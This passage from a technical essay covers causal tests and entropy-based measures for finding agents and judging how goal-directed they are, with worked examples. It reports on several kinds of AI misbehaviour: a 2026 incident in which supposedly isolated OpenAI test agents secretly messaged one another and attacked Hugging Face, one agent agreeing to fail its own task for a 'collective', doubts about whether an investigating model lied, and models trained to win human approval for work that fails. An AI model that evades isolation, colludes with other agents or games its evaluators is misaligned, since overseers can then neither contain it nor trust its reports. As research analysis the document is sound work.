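Assumption 1 also excludes an agent whose decision has no path to its own utility. Kenton and colleagues describe a game with this structure, and a trading example shows the problem. A supplier's model chooses the quality of some goods, and higher quality costs it nothing. A buyer's model places a large or small order without seeing the goods.

| Quality | Order | Supplier's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
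|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Large | 10 | 5 |
| Good | Small | 2 | 1 |
| Poor | Large | 10 | −3 |
| Poor | Small | 2 | 1 |

The supplier's payoff depends only on the order. If an experimenter holds the buyer's rule fixed, quality makes no difference to that payoff, so the supplier has no reason to respond to a change in how it is paid. Algorithm 2 therefore labels both quality and the supplier's payoff as chance nodes. It still finds the buyer, because the order affects the buyer's own payoff.

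But the buyer's best rule depends on the supplier's. The buyer should place large orders if quality is always good and small ones if it is always poor. A supplier that anticipates this will choose good quality and earn 10 instead of 2. The supplier's decision rule affects the buyer's, which affects the order and therefore the supplier's payoff. This chain appears in the mechanised graph, which Kenton and colleagues consider accurate, but Algorithm 2 drops it when converting that graph into a game diagram. They leave generalising the algorithm to future work.

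A designer can look for this kind of influence by letting the buyer's rule adapt. The designer reverses the supplier's payments so that small orders earn more than large ones, then retrains both models. A supplier that steers the buyer will switch to poor quality. Next, the designer fixes the buyer's rule, tells the supplier's developers or model that it is fixed, and reverses the payments again. If the supplier no longer responds, it responded before because of its effect on the buyer's rule. The designer should then manually mark the quality as a decision and the supplier's payoff as its utility.

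Extending the diagram to cover more than one delivery sometimes removes the problem. If quality stays the same over two deliveries and the buyer sees the first delivery before placing its second order, a path leads from the quality through the second order to the supplier's payoff. The ordinary test can then find the supplier's decision.

### Two agents in detail, one at a coarser level

The number of agents can also change when the designer draws fewer variables. Kenton and colleagues give a coarser version of the actor–critic diagram that omits the critic's estimates and both components' own utilities, leaving only A → S → R (action, state, reward).

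In the detailed diagram, changing the reward's mechanism changes the critic's rule, which in turn changes the actor's rule. Leaving out the critic turns this chain into a direct arrow, R̃ → Ã. Suppose action 1 gives an average reward of 0.4 and action 2 gives 0.6. If an experimenter swaps the averages, the critic learns new estimates and the actor switches to action 1. If the actions stop affecting the state, the critic's estimates for both actions become equal, so the swap no longer causes the actor to switch. The arrow is therefore terminal, and Algorithm 2 finds one agent, with A as its decision and R as its utility.

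Both diagrams describe the system accurately, so the choice between them depends on what might change. If developers always train the actor and critic together, they can use the coarse diagram, which is simpler and still shows the incentive to influence the state and the reward. If they might freeze the critic, they need the detailed diagram, because a change in the rewards would then never reach the actor, but the coarse diagram would still predict a response. The coarse diagram also cannot represent a critic that steers its actor towards predictable rewards.

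The actor and critic fit Zac Kenton's expectation that coarse-graining can change the number of agents but not whether there are any. However, he had no results to support this, and coarse-graining can remove every agent from a diagram or introduce agents where there were none.

Combining several variables into one coarse variable can hide the agents among them. Suppose two recommenders compete for ten slots on a web page, and each changes its bids when users' habits change. If a designer replaces their separate choices with the number of filled slots, the new variable always equals ten. It never responds to anything, so the coarse diagram contains no agent.

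An agent can also appear only in a coarser diagram. The slot-machine algorithm's choice of arm counted as a decision only because the modeller averaged over the first round. If the diagram shows every round and treats the previous result as an input, the rule "stay or switch" never changes and there is no decision node. A designer who finds no agents should therefore try at least one finer and one coarser diagram before concluding there are none.

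### An agent inside one component

Sometimes an agent has no node of its own because it is part of a larger component. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and others described one way this could happen. Training might produce a model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. They called such a model a mesa-optimiser and warned that its objective could differ from the one its developers used in training. At the time, the argument was mainly theoretical.

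Researchers have since found evidence of planning inside trained networks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had internal representations of words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending with a different rhyme.

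Similarly, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas Bush and others, 2025) reports that a network trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, formed internal plans and that altering these plans changed its behaviour. The internal maps that Arghal and colleagues found in a language model in 2026 are weaker evidence, because a model can have a map without using it to plan several moves ahead.

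These experiments show that an internal plan can affect the output. They don't show that the plan is a separate agent's decision, because the researchers changed the plan rather than its consequences. A designer can represent such a plan as an extra node between the component's input and its output. Treating the plan as a separate agent's decision would require evidence that it serves a different utility from the one already in the diagram.

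Developers can look for a different utility by comparing the results of retraining with those of reasoning within a run. Suppose they train a coding model on its test score, and retraining it with different tests produces different code. The test score is then the utility that training has shaped the model to serve. Next, they keep the weights fixed and tell the model that nobody will run the tests but a user will rate the code. If the model adapts its code to what the user likes, and stops doing so when told that nobody will record the rating, the finished model also serves the user's approval.

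The comparison works only if the experiment separates the possible goals. For example, somebody has to move the cheese to tell whether a policy seeks it or always goes left. If users always prefer code that passes the tests, the developers have to create cases where satisfying users' preferences and passing the tests conflict before they can tell which one the model aims for.

### An agent spread over several components

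A group can also have abilities or goals that none of its members has, which Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency. In their example, a termite colony can build a mound even though a single termite may be unable to. Attributing the goal of building a mound to the colony also predicts the colony's behaviour well, though it may be unhelpful to attribute that goal to a single termite.

They treat capabilities and goals separately, which matters when deciding whether a group is an agent. For example, they report 2024 experiments in which an adversary used two language models to produce vulnerable code. One model was more capable but had strict safeguards, while the other was weaker and had fewer safeguards. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the combination succeeded 43% of the time. The combination had a new capability, but the goal came from the adversary who divided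 up the work. The diagram therefore needs a decision node for the adversary, but the result doesn't require one for the pair of models.

Hammond and colleagues follow Daniel Dennett in attributing goals to a group whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour. They imagine a social network whose moderation bots gradually shift users' political views, even though each bot only increases engagement or removes unwanted content. Saying that the group "wants" to change people's politics might help predict what happens. To apply the causal test, the designer would also have to change how moderation affects political views while keeping its effect on engagement the same. If none of the bots' rules change in response, the political shift is a side effect rather than a goal of the group.

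As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those based on language models. The closest case they cite is a swarm of simple robots that builds large structures without central control. They suggest using causal games to extend causal tests of goal-directedness to groups. They expect this to be difficult, because some methods for finding a single system's goals, such as examining its internal workings, may not carry over easily to groups.

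### Measuring coordination between language models

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) measured coordination in a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

The game is hard for identical agents. Suppose the target is 57 and ten agents each guess 5, for a total of 50. If they all respond to "too low" by adding 1, the total jumps to 60. If they all then subtract 1, it returns to 50, and they can go back and forth forever. They could reach 57 if seven of them added 1 and three kept their guess, but this requires them to take on different roles.

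In a preliminary experiment, Riedl ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents. Each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%, which implies that a group of 15 had about 37% of the odds of a group of three. Raising the temperature setting from 0 to 1, which makes a model's output more random, increased the odds by about 50%, likely because randomness makes identical agents behave differently.

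The main experiments used groups of ten and compared three prompts. The first contained only the rules of the game. The second added a persona for each agent, with details such as a job and personality. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

To measure coordination, Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide jointly but not individually. For example, suppose each of two agents guesses either high or low, and the next total is too high exactly when their guesses differ. One agent's guess gives no information about that total, but the two guesses together determine it. One of the measures is

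S = I(V_t ; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t} ; V_{t+1}),

where V_t is the group's error in round t, X_{k,t} is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. If S is positive, the group's error predicts its own next value better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions would. The measure can miss synergy when several agents provide the same information, because the sum then counts that information more than once. Riedl therefore used other measures as well, and compared the results with shuffled data to rule out patterns that would arise without coordination.

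Groups with the basic prompt had strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Personas made the agents differ in stable ways, and telling them to think about others made those differences complementary and directed at the goal. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which summarises the results, neither synergy nor shared information predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). The groups did better when their members both worked toward the same goal and played different roles.

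Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the results are good evidence that prompts can change how a group coordinates, but much weaker evidence that the group is an agent. An electronic circuit that compares two inputs can have as much synergy as the pair of agents above, yet its rule never adapts to the effects of its output. Riedl doesn't claim that synergy shows causation beyond the order of events, or that groups outperform a single agent. A causal version of the experiment would change the effects of the total, tell the agents about the change, and check whether their response disappears when the total has no effect.

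### The July 2026 incident

A much larger case of coordination occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

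Each message is a variable that one agent's decision affects and another agent observes, so the correct diagram has paths from one run to another. A designer who trusted the isolation would have drawn each run as a separate diagram and missed these paths, along with the incentives they can create. For example, an agent may have an incentive to influence another agent's work if that work can raise the first agent's score. Evaluators also can no longer treat the runs as independent samples of the model's behaviour.

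It is harder to say whether the agents formed a group agent. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. That is evidence of an emergent capability, but a group can have a new capability without having a goal of its own, as with the two models that produced vulnerable code.

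Some agents' willingness to give up their own results is better evidence of a shared goal. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent whose written reasoning included "We should obey collective". It first tried to delay, then appears to have been persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. An agent that served only its own score would have no reason to do this. But the agent may have been following an instruction without considering the effects. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to see whether the agent still ran the experiment after learning that nobody would use the result.

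The division of labour is ambiguous too. Shivam reports that one agent issued about 10% of all assignments, and that 9 of 30 sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Part of the activity may therefore have been one planner using other agents much as a language model uses a tool. A single planner is unlikely to explain everything, since other agents issued about 90% of assignments, although some of them were passing on parts of its work.

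The group also had no clear boundary, since about 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack. David Rein, a METR employee who didn't work on the investigation, called the agents a "complex mini-society", according to Mother Jones. That may describe them better than "one agent", because a society can contain many agents whose goals only partly overlap.

There is also some doubt about the evidence, because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search the records. They noticed no specific cases of it lying but were not confident they would have detected any. This uncertainty matters most for claims about the agents' reasons, which are harder to verify than claims that two agents exchanged a message.

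The incident is a strong candidate for the kind of collective agency that Hammond and colleagues had not yet seen in early 2025. It remains only a candidate because nobody ran the causal test by changing a consequence for the whole group and measuring how the agents responded.

### How to test for a group agent

Such a test requires a consequence that no component can bring about alone. The components' own scores should stay the same, so that they have no individual reason to respond. The consequence should also be harmless, and the test should take place in a simulation.

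In an invented example, four copies of a coding agent each finish a task and can use their remaining time either to check their own work or to write a note for later agents. Under one rule, the next batch of agents gets extra time if at least three of the four write notes. Under the opposite rule, it gets extra time if at least three check their own work. The extra time doesn't affect the current agents' scores.

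The experimenter tells all four agents which rule applies and counts how often at least three of them write notes. To cut the effect, the experimenter states the same rule but adds that a random draw will decide who gets the extra time. The experimenter then repeats all the conditions with communication blocked. The results might look like this:

| Stated rule | Does the rule take effect? | Three or more notes, with messages | Three or more notes, without messages |
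|---|---|---|---|
| At least three notes | Yes | 85% | 35% |
| No more than one note | Yes | 5% | 25% |
| At least three notes | No | 22% | 32% |
| No more than one note | No | 18% | 27% |

With messages, reversing the rule changes the result by 80 points when the rule takes effect and by only 4 points when it doesn't. Most of the response therefore depends on what the notes bring about. Without messages, the response is only 10 points even when the rule takes effect, so the agents need to communicate to adapt together. In a coarse diagram with one variable for the number of notes, that variable would be a decision and the extra time would be its utility.

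If the response were just as large without messages, each agent would probably be working out the best choice separately. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can fail in the same way on the same inputs. This similarity could also lead them to adapt in the same way. Algorithm 2 would still merge them, because they share a utility. Blocking messages would not stop these agents from acting together, but it would stop most of the coordination in the table.

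The cut also rules out conformity bias, which Reid and colleagues describe as agents reinforcing one another's errors instead of judging independently. If one agent writes a note because the stated rule mentions notes, and the others copy it, they should still write notes when a random draw decides who gets the extra time.

The experimenter should record what all the agents do in each run, as well as the average for each agent. If four agents each write a note half the time and choose independently, at least three will write one in about 31% of runs (5 out of 16). If they all make the same choice every time, at least three will write one in 50% of runs. Each agent's average is the same in both cases, so averages alone would not reveal the coordination.

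To find out which components belong to the group, the experimenter can fix one component's rule at a time and repeat the test. If the others still adapt in the same way, the group doesn't depend on that component alone, but the component may still be a replaceable member. Fixing several replaceable components at once can change how the others adapt, so large groups like the one in the July incident would probably need tests on subsets of components.

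A group may fail to respond because it did not understand the rule or lacked time to coordinate, so the designer should check both before drawing its members as separate agents. If the group does respond, two diagrams are useful. The coarse one shows what the group has an incentive to influence, and the detailed one shows which messages or shared files let its members coordinate and where the designer could intervene.

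## Measuring how goal-directed a component is

The adaptation test gives a yes or no answer, and one small response is enough for a yes. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese 55% of the time, but only 45% of the time when the cheese is harmful. If this change disappears when the mouse's moves have no effect, the mouse passes the test, as would a mouse that never makes a mistake. But a designer may also want to know how strongly a component pursues a goal, or whether a new version pursues it more strongly than the last.

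*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a graded alternative called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a component's behaviour by assuming the component pursues a given utility than by assuming it chooses at random.

### How MEG works

In the paper's example, the floor isn't icy, and the mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right before it moves. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

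Assuming that the mouse wants cheese doesn't determine how often it will succeed, because it may be clumsy. The method therefore considers every average utility the mouse could achieve, and for each one finds the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

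where s is what the mouse sees and β is how strongly it favours the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and a negative β means that it favours the worse option. MEG is then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | pa) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the component's actual policy, and E_π averages over what it sees and does. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts each decision, and the second measures how well a random guess among the n_D options predicts it. The sum adds up their difference over all decisions. Taking the maximum over β finds the level of competence that fits best, so a component doesn't have to be optimal to get a positive score.

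If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to β = ln 2. The score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69 nats, while one that reaches it 55% of the time scores about 0.005.

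The score is also the average evidence each run provides for the goal over random choice. An observer needs ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of evidence to favour the goal by 100 to 1. On average, that takes about 7 runs of the perfect mouse, 24 runs of the 0.8 mouse and 920 runs of the 0.55 mouse.

Often the designer doesn't know which utility function to test. For example, they may suspect that a recommender is trying to change users' opinions, but not know in which direction. They can then calculate MEG for a class of utility functions, such as every possible function of a target variable like the user's opinion, and take the highest score.

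The paper proves three basic properties:

- Multiplying the utility by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score. A simpler method that fixes β at 1 lacks this property, and would rate the perfect mouse as more goal-directed if the designer doubled all the payoffs.
- The score is zero for a policy that chooses uniformly at random, and can never exceed the sum of ln n_D over all the decisions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. Ten two-way choices allow a score of up to 6.9, so designers should only compare raw scores between components that face the same choices.
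- The score is zero for any utility that the component's decisions can't affect.

The first property also holds for negative multipliers, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting it. The paper suggests making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. Designers should probably do this, since seeking an outcome and avoiding it call for different safeguards.

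Another theorem limits what MEG can show about means and ends. If a set of variables blocks every path from a decision to a target, the decision scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. For example, the mouse on the icy floor affects the cheese only through its position. If the mouse always moves right, it scores 0.69 for both cheese and position. MEG can't show which one the mouse wants for its own sake, but the adaptation test can.

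### Results in a small grid world

The paper tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff between them. Wind sometimes pushes it an extra square towards the cliff. The agent gets a reward of 10 for each step in the goal square, −10 for each step on the cliff and −1 for each step elsewhere.

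The first experiment mixed a good policy with random moves. When 10% of the moves were random, the score was 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the best utility function a small neural network could find. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% they were close to zero. The gap at 10% shows that a low score for one utility isn't evidence that a component has no goal. Random steps beside a cliff lose a lot of reward, which probably made the policy look less directed toward the reward than it was.

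The second experiment used optimal policies but enlarged the goal:

| Goal squares in each direction | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence that the policy was trying to reach it. The score for the best utility function found stayed high because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better. In the first row, this score is below the one for the actual reward, which can happen because the search may miss the best function and so gives only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

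These experiments ran on a laptop, which supports the paper's claim that MEG is easier to apply than the procedure from Kenton and colleagues. But calculating MEG still requires running different policies in the environment, and according to the paper, it may be impractical for large systems.

### When the two tests disagree

If a mouse's policy has frozen weights and always reaches the cheese, the mouse will still go to the cheese after an experimenter reverses the payoff to −1 for reaching it and 1 for avoiding it. The policy therefore fails the adaptation test if only the trained network counts. Its MEG score is 0.69 both before and after the reversal, because the unsigned measure gives the worst possible policy the same score as the best.

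The paper acknowledges that its measure may not generalise beyond the conditions in which it is calculated, and suggests applying it to behaviour under interventions, but leaves this to future work. The mouse example shows how this could help. Suppose the payoff is reversed in half the runs and the mouse can see which payoff applies. The table compares three mice, assuming that any response disappears when their moves have no effect.

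| Mouse | Goes to cheese, original payoff | Goes to cheese, reversed payoff | MEG, original payoff | MEG, both payoffs together | Adaptation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0 | Fails |
| Weakly adapting | 55% | 45% | 0.005 | 0.005 | Passes |
| Fully adapting | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 | Passes |

The frozen mouse's combined score is zero because it earns 1 under one payoff and −1 under the other, an average no better than chance. The combined measure separates all three mice, but it needs the same kind of intervention as the adaptation test.

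The designer should use the ordinary MEG score to predict what a component will do if nothing changes. A frozen recommender with a high score for changing users' opinions is a problem now, even if it can't adapt. The designer needs the adaptation test to predict what happens after developers change a reward or add a penalty.

The adaptation test is also the right one for marking decision nodes, since the diagram has to show incentives that would shape behaviour under changed conditions. MEG can then help decide which incentives to address first. Even a weakly adapting component matters if a 10-point shift in its behaviour affects millions of users. Such a shift is also easy to miss, since an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 390 runs under each payoff.

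Both tests depend on which variables the designer chooses. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG score for its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore show very little. Conversely, a component gets a misleadingly low score if the designer leaves out the variable it pursues.

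### Do language models use their full ability?

A low MEG score can mean that a component lacks ability, not that it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

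A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The experiments used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the first task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers also tested the model separately on the subtask of estimating one block's height. They then used its errors there to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully in the full task.

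This example uses invented results for the task with four blocks. The total height of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and that of the two tallest averages 17 cm. If the simulation predicts an average of 16.8 cm for a model and the model's towers average 16.2 cm, the model's score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

The second task was to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. The third also required building the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the chosen one and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia passage. The fourth combined all of these, including the measuring. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

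Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls so small that they may not be real. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

More able models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked similarly on goal-directedness across the four tasks, and this ranking mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

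They also considered whether the models did worse only because the larger tasks had longer contexts. When they led Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in the same context, the models generally did better than on the full task, so context length can't be the whole explanation.

In another experiment, researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first prompt improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and the second worsened them. The second prompt resembles the cut in the adaptation test, but it also included the words "why bother", so the model may have been responding to the discouragement rather than the lack of consequences.

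The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Training may also have rewarded models for short answers or quick completion, and taking few measurements would serve that utility instead. A low score is a reason to check whether the diagram is missing a utility node. The results come from one simple environment and models from 2025 or earlier. The researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies.

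Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, broaden what evaluators measure by proposing five observable dimensions for scoring how far a system functions like an intentional actor. They argue that developers can control this through choices such as how long memory lasts, how deeply the system plans and how freely it uses tools. The scores are meant for deciding how much oversight a system needs, not for identifying its utility.

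### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not whether the system has a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard discuss goals that behaviour can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy succeeds equally. MEG is zero in both cases. They object that zero is also the highest possible score in such cases, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak, because zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal. Still, a mouse may want cheese that it can't reach, so a zero doesn't show that the goal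 is absent. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the ability-based measure could in theory help with such cases.

The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that particular piece or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or save it for later. Two versions of a goal may predict the same behaviour in every test so far. An experimenter can distinguish them with a test where they predict different actions, but one can always propose another version by adding a condition.

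*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) supports part of this concern. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, the paper proves that observers can infer less about an agent's goals when the agent's internal model differs from the real environment or when conditions change. But a designer doesn't need to know every detail of a component's goal. For a coding model, it may be enough to know whether it aims to pass the tests or to do what the user wants.

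A third objection concerns systems with several agents. If two mice watch each other while competing for cheese, each one's best move depends on how the other reasons, and calculating all the possible strategies quickly becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard say that measures built on single-agent diagrams miss this. Causal games can represent both mice, and a designer can score one by holding the other's decision rule fixed, but that score may become inaccurate once the second mouse adapts.

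They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because researchers usually examine a model's activations while it works on a task, not its raw weights.

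The designers of these measures do not appear to have replied directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) comes closest, saying that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit by specifying which objectives are considered. The paper also concedes that the measure shows only that behaviour fits some objective, not that the objective is the agent's own.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on the chosen variables and utilities. But anyone who makes the same choices should get the same score, as with the labels in a diagram. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if people state their assumptions. They recommend simulating several agents in a realistic environment and watching how goal-directed behaviour arises, which would complement a score rather than replace it.

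### Do agents that adapt need a model of the world?

If adapting well requires particular knowledge, a designer might try to test a component for agency by looking for that knowledge in it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that adapting well does require such knowledge in one class of tasks, where the agent's decision affects its utility but not the rest of the environment.

The mouse example shows how the proof works. Suppose there is no ice, the mouse can't see the cheese, and the cheese is normally on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter moves it to the left in a fraction m of runs and tells the mouse the value of m. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9(1 − m), so the best choice switches from right to left when m passes about 44%. An observer who sees the mouse switch at that point can calculate the original 90%. The mouse couldn't switch at the right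 point in every such test without having that information in some form.

In almost all such tasks, an observer can recover the rest of the causal model in the same way. If the agent's performance falls slightly short, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. The paper also proves the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after a change.

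Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the idea to agents whose actions change the environment. They consider an agent that can pursue goals with up to n steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices between pairs of goals, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

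√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.25 for goals of up to 10 steps and 0.075 for goals of up to 100. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its choices may reveal nothing useful about these probabilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) belongs to the same line of research.

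These theorems show that an observer can extract a world model from a policy by querying its choices. They don't show where the network stores that information, so they don't provide a test of a component's internals. The methods also start with a known utility or goal, so they can't discover a component's goal. A world model isn't evidence of a goal either, since a weather forecasting program may have an excellent model of the weather without choosing anything to influence it.

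A component can also pass the adaptation test without a broad world model, because the test requires only one suitable response, while the theorems require good performance across many changes or goals. If a component clearly lacks information about part of its environment, the designer can infer that it won't adapt reliably to changes there, but can't infer that its output is a chance node.

Internal evidence is more useful for explaining failures. In the grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues, an average of 57.9% of the language model's wrong moves would have been optimal on the map the researchers decoded from its activations. This is evidence that a wrong move can come from a wrong map, though some of these moves may have matched the map by chance.

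The researchers then tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing its activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's choice of action changed only when they replaced the activations in all the layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions where they had decoded the map had no effect, so they haven't established that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

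## A worked example with a planner, a reviewer, a search tool and a human rater

The whole procedure is easier to follow on one small system. All the system's numbers are invented.

A language model called the planner produces either sound work, which is careful but plain, or showy work, which looks impressive but often fails. A second model, the reviewer, passes or rejects each piece of work. A human then rates every piece, including the rejected ones, without seeing the reviewer's verdict. The planner also uses a search tool, which is a fixed index for now and affects none of the results below.

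The variables are:

- P, the planner's work, which is sound or showy;
- S, whether the work truly succeeds, with probability 0.9 if sound and 0.3 if showy;
- R, the reviewer's verdict;
- H, whether the human rates the work well, with probability 0.45 if sound and 0.8 if showy;
- U_P, the planner's reward, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection;
- U_R, the reviewer's reward, which is 1 if its verdict matches the human's rating and 0 otherwise.

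P has arrows to S, R and H. R has arrows to both rewards, and H has an arrow to U_R. No arrow leaves S, because neither reward depends on true success.

One round is one piece of work, and only retraining counts as adaptation. Unless stated otherwise, retraining begins from each model's original starting point, and the reviewer's training data include some work of each type.

### Two drawings of the reviewer

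Before training the reviewer, the designer finds that it passes 70% of sound work and 40% of showy work. The designer draws R as a chance node with these rates. The planner then earns 0.7 on average for sound work and 0.4 for showy work, so the diagram predicts that it will do sound work and succeed 90% of the time.

If the designer draws R as a decision, the reviewer's pass rates depend on which verdict matches the human more often.

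| Work | Match rate if the reviewer passes it | Match rate if the reviewer rejects it | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.45 | 0.55 | Reject |
| Showy | 0.80 | 0.20 | Pass |

The trained reviewer rejects all sound work and passes all showy work. The planner now gets 0 for sound work and 1 for showy work, so it switches to showy work and success falls to 0.3.

Early in training, the chance-node drawing would look correct. The planner does sound work until the reviewer's pass rate for sound work drops below its pass rate for showy work. A short trial could miss this change, because the human rates sound work well almost half the time. It takes about 270 ratings of sound work before there is a 95% chance that most of them are poor.

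Research on real models supports the assumption that work can be approved even when it fails. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two small language models, one to answer questions and one to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program. Training raised the share of programs people approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely raised the share that were correct.

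The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. But the scoring rule stayed fixed while the model trained, so the experiment doesn't show how a reviewer would adapt.

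### Running the test

To test the reviewer, the experimenter changes the human's rates to 0.9 for sound work and 0.2 for showy work. In a simulation, this means editing two numbers, but with a real person it might mean providing a checklist for spotting showy work.

After retraining, both models reverse their behaviour. The reviewer passes sound work, which matches the human rater's verdict 90% of the time, and rejects showy work, which matches it 80% of the time. The planner switches to sound work, and success rises to 0.9.

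This result doesn't show which model responds to the human directly. To find out, the experimenter can keep one model as it was under the original rates and retrain the other.

| Models that retrain | Reviewer passes | Planner's work | Success | Reviewer matches the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Only showy work | Showy | 0.3 | 20% |
| Planner only | Only showy work | Showy | 0.3 | 20% |
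| Reviewer only | Only sound work | Showy | 0.3 | 80% |
| Both | Only sound work | Sound | 0.9 | 90% |

The reviewer responds to the human's rates even when the planner stays the same, so there is an arrow H̃ → R̃. If the reviewer stays the same, the planner doesn't respond to those rates, so there is no arrow H̃ → P̃ and the human's rates affect the planner only through the reviewer.

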